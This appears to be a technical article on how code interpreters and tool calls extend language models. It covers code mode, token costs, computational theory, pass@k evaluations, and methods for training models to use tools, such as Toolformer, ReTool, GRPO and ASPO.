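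Chat also gave each conversation a new file system that no other conversation could read. Work kept a separate folder for each session, and Willison had accumulated 171 of them. As far as Willison could tell, all running Work sessions shared the storage, and a change in one immediately appeared in the others. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a university support page, likewise lists internet access and files that last across sessions, though it may only repeat what OpenAI told its customers.

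A user could therefore upload the sales file to Work once, get the totals, and come back the next month to add new rows. In Chat, they would have to upload the file again for each new conversation. With shared storage, however, two sessions could edit `sales.csv` at the same time, or a new session could use last month's copy by mistake. A harmful file could also remain in storage for later sessions to read.

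Codex on a laptop and Work in the cloud are therefore set up in nearly opposite ways. Codex can read widely on a laptop that holds years of private files, so it starts with the network closed. The cloud machine holds only what the user or the agent has put there, so opening the network exposes less. But if the user uploads confidential sales data, a misled program could still send it out over an open network. Restricting Work to a few sites would lower that risk.

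Work also includes a full web browser. If a site needs a login, the user can take over and type the password directly, so the password never enters the model's context.

### Code mode

In an ordinary code interpreter, the model's program can process files but can't call the system's other tools. In code mode, the harness provides those tools as functions the program can call.

Suppose the sales data are in a company database, and its `query_sales` tool returns all the rows for one month. The model could write:

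```javascript
const months = ["2025-01", "2025-02", /* ... */ "2025-12"];
const results = await Promise.all(
  months.map(m => tools.query_sales({ month: m })));
return months.map((m, i) =>
  m + " " + results[i].rows.reduce((sum, r) => sum + r.amount, 0).toFixed(2));
```

The program sends all twelve queries at once, adds up each month's amounts and returns twelve lines. The 40,000 rows pass through the program's memory and never reach the model.

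CodeAct, a research method from 2024, had models act by writing Python that could call several tools and loop over the results. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published its version for MCP tools in 2025, and Ronacher credits the company with the name "code mode". Anthropic released a version called programmatic tool calling late that year, in the same announcement as its tool search. In Anthropic's own tests on complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297.

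In 2026, Claude Code gained Code Mode, an experimental feature that lets Claude run tool calls from code. It is off by default. In an example from Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode*, a user wants to raise a retry limit in a project. Claude writes a few lines of JavaScript that find the right file, make the edit and run the tests, and then reads only the file's location and the test output. Anthropic suggests the feature for changes that repeat across many files, for searches that need filtering, and for independent commands that can run together.

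The program doesn't have to run in the same place as the model's other code. In Pi, the coding harness that Ronacher describes, shell commands run in an execution environment, which may be a sandbox on another machine. Code-mode programs run in a small sandbox next to the harness. These programs have limited memory and no direct access to the network or to files, so they can affect the outside world only by calling tools, but they can save data in the session's record for a later program to load.

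### A token comparison

The number of tokens that code mode saves depends on what the tools return. We assume that the instructions and tool descriptions take 2,000 tokens, a single call takes 50, and the program above takes 200. Each month's rows take about 50,000 tokens, at 15 tokens a row, and the program's twelve lines of output take 150. The table counts every token the model reads, including text it reads again on a later pass.

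| How the model gets the totals | Passes | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve parallel calls that return rows | 2 | 604,600 |
| One program that adds up the rows | 2 | 4,350 |
| Twelve parallel calls that return one total each (20 tokens) | 2 | 4,840 |
| The same twelve calls, one at a time | 13 | 31,460 |

Code mode cuts the token count by more than 99% when the tool returns rows. If the database can compute the totals itself, the saving over parallel calls drops to about 10%. Code mode still saves most of the tokens compared with calls made one at a time, because it needs two passes instead of thirteen, although prompt caching greatly lowers the price of rereading much of the context on each pass. A large percentage saving therefore depends as much on the chosen task as on code mode itself.

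### What code mode makes harder

The model doesn't see the data that the program filters out. If the database lists refunds as positive amounts, a model that reads only twelve totals probably won't notice, though it may if it also reads some rows. Ronacher reports that agents often look at five to ten items first and then write a program for the rest. Looking at a few items first catches a problem that appears in most rows but can easily miss one that affects one row in a thousand.

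Errors are also harder to trace. In the program above, if the query for July fails, `Promise.all` raises an error and the program returns none of the other eleven results. With separate calls, the model would receive eleven good results and one error, and could repeat just the July query. A program can avoid this problem by recording the outcome of each call, but the model may not write it that way.

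A failed query can safely be rerun, but rerunning a program that sends email can send duplicates. Suppose the program then emails a sales total to each of twelve regional managers and stops with an error after the seventh message. If the model corrects the mistake and reruns the whole program, seven managers get the message twice. To avoid this, the program needs to keep a list of the messages it has sent, and the corrected version has to check that list before sending more.

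Approval also becomes harder. With separate calls, a harness can show the user each email before sending it. But one line of a program may email every address in a list, and the list may come from a query that hasn't run yet, so whoever approves the program approves messages to people who aren't named in it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether actions can go ahead, and it reviews the program rather than each call. The conversation shows the user the calls, such as the changes an edit made, but hides the code until the user opens it.

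A harness can instead check each call while the program runs, and pause the program to ask for the user's approval before it sends an email. These pauses bring back some of the waiting that code mode was meant to remove. Also, if the user refuses the eighth email, the program has already sent the first seven.

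## Why running code lets the system solve more

Code execution saves tokens and also lets a system solve problems that the same language model gets wrong by itself. An interpreter carries out every step of a program exactly, so a loop over 40,000 rows is as reliable as a loop over ten. A few lines of code can replace millions of written steps. When a program fails, the error message can give the model information it lacked, such as the real column names in the sales file.

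### How small errors add up

A model that totals 40,000 sales by writing out the arithmetic can easily fail because small errors compound. Consider a bare model, meaning one that can only write text, that never catches its errors. If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per step, that is about 37% for 1,000 steps and about 0.0045% for 10,000. To get all 10,000 steps right half the time, the model would need an error rate of about one in 14,000 steps.

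This formula underestimates the success rate of a model that checks its work. If the model catches and fixes 99 of every 100 errors, it completes 10,000 steps correctly about 90% of the time, although the checking uses more tokens. With an interpreter, the model only has to write a correct program, and the program doesn't get longer as the number of steps grows.

In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that writing a solution as code, which is more precise than ordinary prose, made no measurable difference to accuracy until an interpreter ran the code. They gave six models 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and graph problems. The models got 17.2% right when they reasoned in ordinary language, and 17.4% when they wrote a Python program and worked out its output themselves in text. When Python ran those same programs,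 the score rose to 48.8%.

The gap between simulated and real execution grew on harder tasks. Even with Python, just over half the answers were wrong, because a wrong program still gives a wrong answer when it is run exactly. The six models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small or old by now, and a current model can probably trace much longer programs before making a mistake.

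*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) describes a task of adjustable length in which a model reconstructs a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, the model gets the earlier terms and a new batch of examples. It has to compute what the earlier terms contribute to each example, cancel that out, and find the next term from what remains. The prompt contains all the information the model needs, but the amount of calculation grows with every term.

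Koplow and colleagues found that without tools, the models' chance of finding the next term collapsed as the formula grew, and that it collapsed sooner for small models than for frontier models. They saw no such collapse when the models could write and run code. Missing knowledge can't explain the failures, so the models must have failed at carrying out the calculation. However, Koplow and colleagues designed the task to have no shortcuts, and many real problems have some.

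### What a transformer can compute in text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which predict each token by passing their input through a fixed number of layers, so each prediction takes the same number of sequential steps however hard the problem is. Theorists have shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed depth and a reasonable number of gates, where each gate can count how many of its inputs are on.

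Some simple-looking tasks probably fall outside TC⁰. One is simulating arbitrary finite-state machines, which are devices that update their state after each symbol they read. Another is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. These results depend on standard conjectures about complexity classes, which most computer scientists believe.

Written intermediate steps change this, because each token the model writes can carry information to the next prediction. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the steps add for an input of length n:

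| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every task that a finite-state machine can do, and some others |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

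In the proof of the positive results, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, generating one token per machine step. The proof assumes an idealized form of attention (the mechanism that lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens) and slight changes to the usual architecture. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate steps stay inside TC⁰, and that a transformer with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

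In principle, a bare model that can write unlimited intermediate tokens can compute anything a Python program can. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't even rule out totaling the sales file in a single prediction. The system's advantage is usually that it needs less computing time and is more reliable. At one token per step and 100 tokens a second, a bare model would need about 116 days for a billion-step calculation, while a laptop needs seconds or minutes. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is "likely intractable in practice".

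### Lin and Xu's proof

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) tried to prove that an interpreter extends what a model can do. Tool-integrated reasoning means solving a problem by alternating written reasoning with tool calls. They started from a theory that reinforcement learning on text alone only changes the odds of solutions the model could already produce, and argued that a tool removes this limit.

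They call the full text of one attempt, including any tool results, a trajectory. The support of a model, for a given prompt x, is the set of all trajectories y with a probability above zero. This set is too generous to be useful. The sampling formula for next tokens never gives a probability of exactly zero, so unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, the support contains every possible text. Lin and Xu therefore use the empirical support, which keeps only trajectories with at least some minimum probability ε:

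supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

Their first theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of a bare model is strictly smaller than that of the same model with a tool. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that gives a random string of m bits for each new question and repeats the same string whenever the question comes up again. Suppose a solution needs the oracle's answer. The system with the tool asks the oracle. The bare model has to guess m bits, so its probability of producing the same trajectory y* is:

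p_text(y* | x) = p_tool(y* | x) × 2⁻ᵐ

If the system with the tool produces y* half the time and m is 20, the bare model produces it about once in two million attempts. Setting the threshold ε at one in a million therefore includes y* for the system but excludes it for the bare model.

The proof also has to show that the system can still find every solution the bare model could. Lin and Xu point out that the system can always choose not to call the tool. This keeps the probability of a text-only solution above zero, but not necessarily above ε. If the bare model finds a solution in 2% of attempts, and the system uses Python in half its attempts, the text-only solution may drop to 1%. Letting the user switch the tool off closes this gap, but without that option a model can lose some solutions when it gets a tool.

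A bigger problem is that a random oracle has little in common with a Python interpreter. The oracle's answers are random and appear nowhere in the model's weights or input, so the model can't derive them by reasoning. A Python program's output usually follows from the program and its data, and a model that has both can work it out in text. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealized version of hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns any file into 256 random-looking bits. But SHA-256 is a published procedure that a model could follow step by step. If it took 5,000 written steps, and the model got each one right 99.99% of the time, it would compute the hash correctly about 61% of the time. Under the factor in the theorem, its chance would be 2⁻²⁵⁶, which is less than 1 in 10⁷⁷.

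The theorem fits tools that supply missing information much better, and Lin and Xu extend their argument to search engines in an appendix. A model can't deduce this morning's exchange rate, for example. Whether the sales file is a similar problem depends on where the rows are. If they exist only in the sandbox, a model without tools can only guess the totals, just as it can only guess the oracle's answers. If the user pastes the rows into the prompt, the model has the data it needs and only has to work out a long sum.

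### Solutions that fit in a token budget

Lin and Xu's second theorem is about computation, so it comes closer to explaining what a code interpreter does. It groups trajectories by strategy, meaning their core algorithm. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model has any chance of carrying it out within B tokens, counting the prompt, the model's output, and all tool inputs and outputs. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while the same check in prose needs a passage for each number.

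The theorem should state that for every token budget, there is a problem size beyond which only the system with the tool can carry out the strategy. This matches the proof, where the problem size is chosen after the budget. The printed version has the conditions in the wrong order, so it requires a single problem size at which the tool gives an advantage under every budget. No such size exists, because a big enough budget is sufficient for any fixed size. At ten tokens per number, a budget of one million tokens runs out after 100,000 numbers, but ten million tokens are enough for a million numbers.

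Even in the corrected form, the advantage depends on where the data are. Lin and Xu give the example of a single Python call that solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. Such a system has a million coefficients, so the call is short only if the coefficients are already in the sandbox or a short formula generates them. If the model has to write them out, it runs out of tokens with or without Python. The three-line program for the monthly totals is short because the harness has already put `sales.csv` where Python can read it.

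The theorem also covers token counts but not running time. A short program that tries all 2⁶⁰ combinations of 60 switches would take about 36 years at a billion combinations a second, and a well-designed harness would stop it long before then. A model that can't carry out one strategy may also have another. For example, writing out every step of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to N is impractical for large N, but the formula N(N + 1)/2 gives the answer in one line.

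### Measuring the difference with pass@k

Lin and Xu tested their claims on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning to train it to solve math problems with Python, on 10,000 problems from a public dataset called DAPO. They then compared it with a text-only model on Omni-MATH-512 and on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American math competition with 30 problems per year. Omni-MATH-512 contains the 512 hardest olympiad-level problems whose answers a program could check reliably, drawn from a larger collection. Each response could have up to 16,384 tokens.

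They measured performance with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice p is unknown, so evaluators make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The standard estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Evaluators compute pass@k for each problem and average the results.

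Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging, because models with the same average pass@1 can differ greatly at higher k. A model that always solves one of two problems and never solves the other has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. A model that solves each problem half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

Lin and Xu's results, in percent, were:

| Test | Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
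|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | With Python | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Text only | 63.3 | 83.1 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | With Python | 68.4 | 91.2 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Text only | 51.8 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | With Python | 51.3 | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | Text only | 35.9 | 55.7 | 68.4 |

The model with Python did better at every number of attempts. On Omni-MATH-512, it scored about as well with one attempt as the text-only model did with eight. With 256 attempts, it solved 79 of the 512 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. On AIME, the differences with 256 attempts were only two problems in 2024 and three in 2025.

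A high pass@256 doesn't mean that a user would get the right answer. A user who asks once succeeds at the pass@1 rate, and with 256 attempts someone would still have to recognize a correct one. Lucky guesses also count toward pass@256. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

### Did the tool or the training make the difference?

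Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version of Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, and they plot its accuracy during training. But in the pass@k comparison, they describe only the model with Python as trained this way and label the text-only one just "Qwen3 8B", so the baseline was probably the original model without the extra training. If so, the gap in the table combines the effect of Python with the effect of training on 10,000 math problems.

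This matters most at k = 1, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model more consistent at problems it can already sometimes solve. It may matter less at k = 256. Lin and Xu cite earlier research in which text-only models gained from reinforcement learning at k = 1 but fell behind their own starting models at high k. If Qwen3-8B behaves the same way, the original model was harder to beat at k = 256 than a trained one would have been, and the 15.4% figure is fair or even a little low. Only a test of the trained text-only model could settle that.

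The token limit probably held back the text-only model too. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B without tools at a limit of about 10,000 tokens. It scored 44.6% on AIME 2024 and 32.5% on AIME 2025, nearly 20 points below Lin and Xu's text-only results at 16,384 tokens. Its responses averaged over 9,000 tokens, so many must have hit the limit. The two teams also used different sampling temperatures, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a limit well above 16,384 tokens would probably narrow the gap between the text-only model and the one that runs code further.

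Bai and colleagues ran the comparison that Lin and Xu seem to have left out. They tested another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on AIME before and after reinforcement learning, each time with text only and with code. Code raised pass@k with or without the extra training. As k grew, the original models matched or overtook the trained ones. This supports Lin and Xu's main conclusion, that code extends the set of problems a model can solve. It also suggests that much of the gap they found at k = 1 may come from training.

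Another way to isolate the tool's effect is to train one model to work both with and without Python, then test it each way. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with TRICE-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model. With the same weights and a limit of 80,000 tokens, Python raised the model's score from 89.2% to 99.2% on AIME 2025, from 71.0% to 82.5% on BeyondAIME (a harder set), and from zero to 16.7% on APEX 2025 (a collection of olympiad problems). These gains are hard to attribute to unequal training or a tight token limit.

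Before this training, though, turning on Python lowered the model's BeyondAIME score from 66.0% to 58.0%. The model made almost no calls, so it could gain little from the interpreter, and the changed prompt alone seems to have disrupted its reasoning.

### More than a calculator

Python also helps on problems poorly suited to a standard algorithm, which suggests that it does more than arithmetic. Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate how far each Omni-MATH-512 problem lent itself to a standard algorithm, on a scale from 1 to 5. Python helped most on the most algorithmic problems, but it still raised pass@256 by about 9% on problems rated 2.5 or lower.

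This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Gemini's rating depended on the solution it was shown, and a problem with an elegant abstract solution may have a cruder one that a computer can find. These problems also have short final answers that a program can check. A model can compute a few small cases, spot the pattern and answer correctly, which wouldn't be enough if the task were to write a proof. Bai and colleagues found large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but only marginal gains in geometry, where setting up the problem is often the hard part.

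Lin and Xu found three patterns in how their model used code. In one, the model reasoned first and turned the problem into something a program could search. For example, it was asked to count the pairs of whole numbers m and n, each up to 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n of another fits in a certain circle. The model derived an equation that such a polygon must satisfy, then wrote a program to look for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs. The program compared signs at the ends of two intervals, which can miss two solutions inside one interval, so it didn't prove that its count of 940 was correct.

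In other cases the model used code to explore. For example, it guessed from a simple example that the answer to an algebra problem was √3, tried more examples numerically, and then went back to the algebra for a general argument. In the remaining pattern, the model uses Python as a calculator, doing the tedious part of a method it already knows. Lin and Xu's training method, ASPO, encourages the model to call Python earlier, when it can still explore.

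Cheng and colleagues also found that TRICE-30B used code more often to explore and discover than to do exact arithmetic. One of their examples shows why the timing matters. The problem is to count the different necklaces of 16 red and blue beads in which no three neighboring beads have the same color, treating necklaces as the same if one can be turned or flipped into the other. A standard method is to count the colorings that each of the 32 possible turns and flips leaves unchanged, then average the counts.

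The original model did the whole derivation in text and got 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be a number of necklaces. It then called Python once, with the same mistaken assumptions written into the program. The code ran without an error, but it used whole-number division, which dropped the fraction, and the model answered 75. TRICE-30B had Python count the valid colorings from the start, also without an error, and used each result in the next step. It got 88, the correct answer.

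The evidence that error messages help is mixed. Bai and colleagues examined 960 responses to AIME problems from their trained model, of which 345 were correct. About 39% of the correct responses included code that failed to run, and they take this as a sign that errors prompt useful corrections. But 64% of the wrong responses also included failed code, and the other 36% had no error message that could have prompted a correction. All the code ran in 60.6% of the correct responses, and the last piece of code ran in 65.5%, so only about 5% recovered from a failure and ended with working code. In about a third of the correct responses, the last program failed and the model reached the right answer anyway.

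Some of the difference between good and bad use of code may come from how the model works through a problem. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models on puzzles and math problems. Qwen3-8B got 66.5% correct, while the other two got 36.2% and 10.3%. It abandoned a failing approach and tried another in 44% of its responses, while the weaker models did so in 9% and 7%. It also checked intermediate results and worked backward from the goal more often.

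The three models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that these habits cause success. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues therefore also trained models to use the habits. After reinforcement learning, this training raised the average math score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 44.7% to 49.5% and that of a related coding model from 51.6% to 52.8%. It lowered the score of Qwen3-8B from 74.0% to 65.6%, perhaps because the new examples replaced habits that already worked well.

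Calling tools more often doesn't seem to help in itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su et al., 2026) found that attempts whose tool use took more compute tended to be less accurate. Problem difficulty could explain this, since a model stuck on a hard problem may keep running code.

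## How models are trained to use tools

A model gains little from a code interpreter if it rarely calls the interpreter or only uses it to confirm an answer it has already reached. Developers therefore teach models when to call a tool, what to put in the call and how to use the result. In 2022, they could do this by putting a few examples in the prompt. They also trained models on text that contained tool calls. Since 2025, much of the research has trained models by having them practice on problems whose answers a program can check.

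### Programs from examples in the prompt

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, got a model to write programs without changing its weights. They put a few solved problems in the prompt, each with a short Python program as its solution, and then added a new problem. One of their examples asks how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. A program in this style is:

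```python
dollars_at_start = 23
cost_of_bagels = 5 * 3
answer = dollars_at_start - cost_of_bagels
```

Python ran the program once, and its output, 8, was the final answer. The model never read the output, so it couldn't correct a program that failed. Program of Thoughts, which Wenhu Chen and colleagues published the same month, also had the model write the program and left the computation to an interpreter.

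OpenAI's Codex solved 65.6% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when it reasoned in words, and 72.0% when it wrote programs. Gao and colleagues also made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex then solved 23.1% by reasoning in words and 61.2% by writing programs. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the model's written reasoning was nearly the same with small and large numbers, so its main problem was arithmetic. These results are outdated, since current models do such sums easily without a tool.

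Sampling several answers and taking the most common one also helped. When Codex answered each GSM8K question 40 times, reasoning in words reached 78.0% and writing programs reached 80.4%, narrowing the gap from 6.4 points to 2.4.

### Toolformer's filter

Examples in a prompt take up tokens in every conversation, and somebody has to choose them for each kind of task. *Toolformer* (2023) instead fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use tools. Researchers at Meta wrote only a handful of examples for each tool. GPT-J then added tool calls to ordinary web text, and a filter kept the useful calls.

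A text might contain the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Given a prompt with examples of calculator calls, the model computes the probability that a call starts at each position in the sentence. The software keeps the most likely positions above a threshold and samples several calls at each. One might be `Calculator(400 / 1400)`, just before "29%". The software runs all the calls, and the calculator returns 0.29 for this one.

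The filter then measures whether the result makes the following text easier to predict. It uses the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that really come next. For a call at position i in a text of n tokens, with some extra text z placed at the front, the loss is:

L(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ × log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j from i to n

The weights w add up to 1 and fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth. Later tokens count for nothing, so a call has to help right where it appears. The method compares two losses:

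L⁺ = L(the call with its result)

L⁻ = the smaller of L(no extra text) and L(the call without its result)

It keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ f, where f is a threshold. L⁻ includes the call without its result because the wording of a call can reveal part of the answer, and the result has to add something beyond that.

Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.05 with no extra text, 0.08 after the bare call and 0.90 after the call with its result, and no other probability changes. The difference is 1/3 × (log 0.90 − log 0.08), or about 0.81, so this call passes a threshold of 0.5 but not 1. The choice of threshold matters a lot for rare tools such as the calculator, which had 3,680 training examples left at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1 and 138 at 2.

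The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the same web text with the remaining calls inserted, after which the model could start a call by itself. On three sets of short statements with a missing fact, the trained model beat the best version of GPT-J without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It sent 98.1% of these questions to a question-answering tool that was itself a language model with access to retrieved text, so the scores depend heavily on that tool.

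The filter can find only calls that help predict existing text, which excludes calls that total a private sales file. In tests, the model could make only one call per input, a limit the researchers set to stop it from calling tools endlessly, so it couldn't guess a column name, read the error and try again.

### Imitating recorded sessions

Developers can teach longer sequences of tool calls by fine-tuning a model on complete tool-use sessions. A recorded session for the sales file would contain the request, the call with the wrong column name, the error, the corrected call and the reply. Training raises the probability of the recorded calls and reasoning, given everything before them. People recorded the sessions for WebGPT by hand, but developers now often generate them with a stronger model or adapt them from existing solutions.

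In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with written solutions to math problems and replaced calculations done by hand with code and its output. They threw out any session that ended in a wrong answer. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the rest raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 40.9%.

A model trained this way may learn the habits in the recordings better than the reasons for them. Suppose every recorded tool takes a month in the form "2025-01", but a company's `query_sales` tool needs "Jan 2025". The model may still send "2025-01", even though the tool's description gives the right format. Feng and colleagues argue that supervised training often fails outside the patterns it covers. In *ToolRL*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) likewise say that it struggles with unfamiliar or complex tool use. Both papers cite this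 weakness as a reason to use reinforcement learning, the method they propose.

Imitation can also damage skills the model already has. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model that reasons at length, on the sessions published with ReTool. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 52.2% to 17.4%. The sessions contained fairly short reasoning, which the model seems to have copied. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised the score to only 23.3%.

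### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning requires problems with known answers, but not a recorded solution to each one. The model attempts the same problem several times, making real tool calls, and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each session against the others in its group. If session i earns reward rᵢ, its group-normalized advantage is:

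Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model tries to total the sales file four times, earning 1 for correct totals and 0 for wrong ones. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each wrong attempt gets −0.58. If three are correct, each gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success or failure therefore has the largest effect. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason to train on hard problems. Li and colleagues dropped every problem their test model solved more than 60% of the time.

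The advantage applies to the whole session, which includes tool results that the model didn't write. Developers exclude those tokens with a loss mask. Let mₜ be 1 if the model wrote token yₜ and 0 if a tool supplied it. Leaving out some details that keep training stable, each update tries to increase this quantity for a session that began with input x:

A × Σ mₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

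The model still reads the tool results, but a mask excludes them from the training loss. Without the mask, rewarding a correct answer would also train the model to generate a search engine's passages itself, which is close to training it to make up results.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the mask. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each query returned three passages, and the model earned a reward only if its answer exactly matched the reference. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the model got 43.1% right when trained with the mask and 34.3% without it, and it did better with the mask on all seven sets.

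The training also taught the model to search better than a fixed procedure could. A standard retrieval system, which looked up passages once and gave them to the model, scored 30.4%. A model trained by reinforcement learning without search scored 27.6%. As training went on, the model made more searches per question. The skill carried over to new questions, since five of the seven question sets were not used in training, but the search tool was always the same.

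Jin and colleagues got the 43.1% with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward and computes advantages from that estimate instead of a group average. In their tests, GRPO learned faster, but its rewards collapsed after many steps. GRPO scored 35.0% from the same starting model, though it did slightly better than PPO when they started from the instruction-tuned version.

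### ReTool against text-only training

Feng and colleagues also used PPO, after the supervised stage described above. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with nothing extra for using code or for code that ran. They excluded the interpreter's output and errors from the loss. For comparison, they trained a text-only version with its own supervised stage. The scores are percentages, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

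| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, after 1,080 steps of reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| With code, after supervised training only | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| With code, after 400 more steps of reinforcement learning | 67.0 | 49.3 |

Training on recorded sessions alone therefore brought the model to about the same score as text-only reinforcement learning, and practice with the interpreter added most of the remaining gain. The final advantage over text-only training was 27 points on one year's test and 13 on the next year's. Part of that advantage may come from a weak text-only recipe, since s1-32B, a text-only model of the same size from another team, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. The step counts also don't directly compare training time, because a step with code includes time in the sandbox.

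The model's behavior also changed during training. Its responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, its programs grew to nearly five times as many lines, and by the end almost 98% of responses contained code. It also started to repair failed programs. In one case it called a function it hadn't defined, read the error and wrote a new version that included the function. Feng and colleagues describe this as emergent because their recorded sessions didn't specifically teach it. But the original model may well have learned some debugging from code and forum posts in its pretraining.

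### How a bonus for early code can backfire

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't control when the model uses its tools. Lin and Xu noticed that their models often did most of the reasoning in text and ran code only at the end. They tried adding a small bonus for correct answers when the model had called Python early, but training collapsed.

Group normalization explains why. Suppose all four sessions in a group are correct, and their bonuses are 0.10, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.10, from the earliest call to the latest:

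| First call | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Early | 1 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.63 |
| Late | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| Latest | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | −1.26 |

Subtracting the mean removes the 1 that every session earned for being correct. Dividing by the standard deviation, here only 0.079, then magnifies the small differences that remain. As a result, training pushes the model away from two correct solutions about as hard as it would push it away from wrong ones. Making the bonuses a hundred times smaller wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would also be a hundred times smaller and the advantages would stay the same.

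A wrong answer in the group mostly hides the problem. If the last session had earned 0, the four advantages would be 0.72, 0.61, 0.39 and −1.72, so those of the three correct sessions would all still be positive. But all-correct groups tend to become more common as the model improves.

Lin and Xu's alternative, ASPO (advantage shaping policy optimization), first computes the advantage from correctness alone and only then adjusts it. For each correct session that contains code:

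Aᵢ = Cᵢ + clip(δ × (pᵢ − mean of p) / (mean of L), −kCᵢ, kCᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the advantage from correctness, pᵢ is the position of the first code call, and L stands for the response lengths. The means cover only the correct sessions that contain code. The coefficient δ is negative, so early calls raise the advantage. The clip function keeps the adjustment within a fraction k of the original advantage. Because k is below 1, a correct session that started with a positive advantage still has a positive advantage after the adjustment.

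In a group with three correct answers and one wrong one, C is 0.58 for each correct session. If the correct sessions make their first calls at tokens 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, the average response is 8,000 tokens long, δ is −2 and k is 0.7, then the unclipped adjustments are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Clipping limits them to between −0.40 and 0.40, so the final advantages are 0.98, 0.58 and 0.17. In an all-correct group, C is zero, so the adjustment is also zero and ASPO does not encourage early code.

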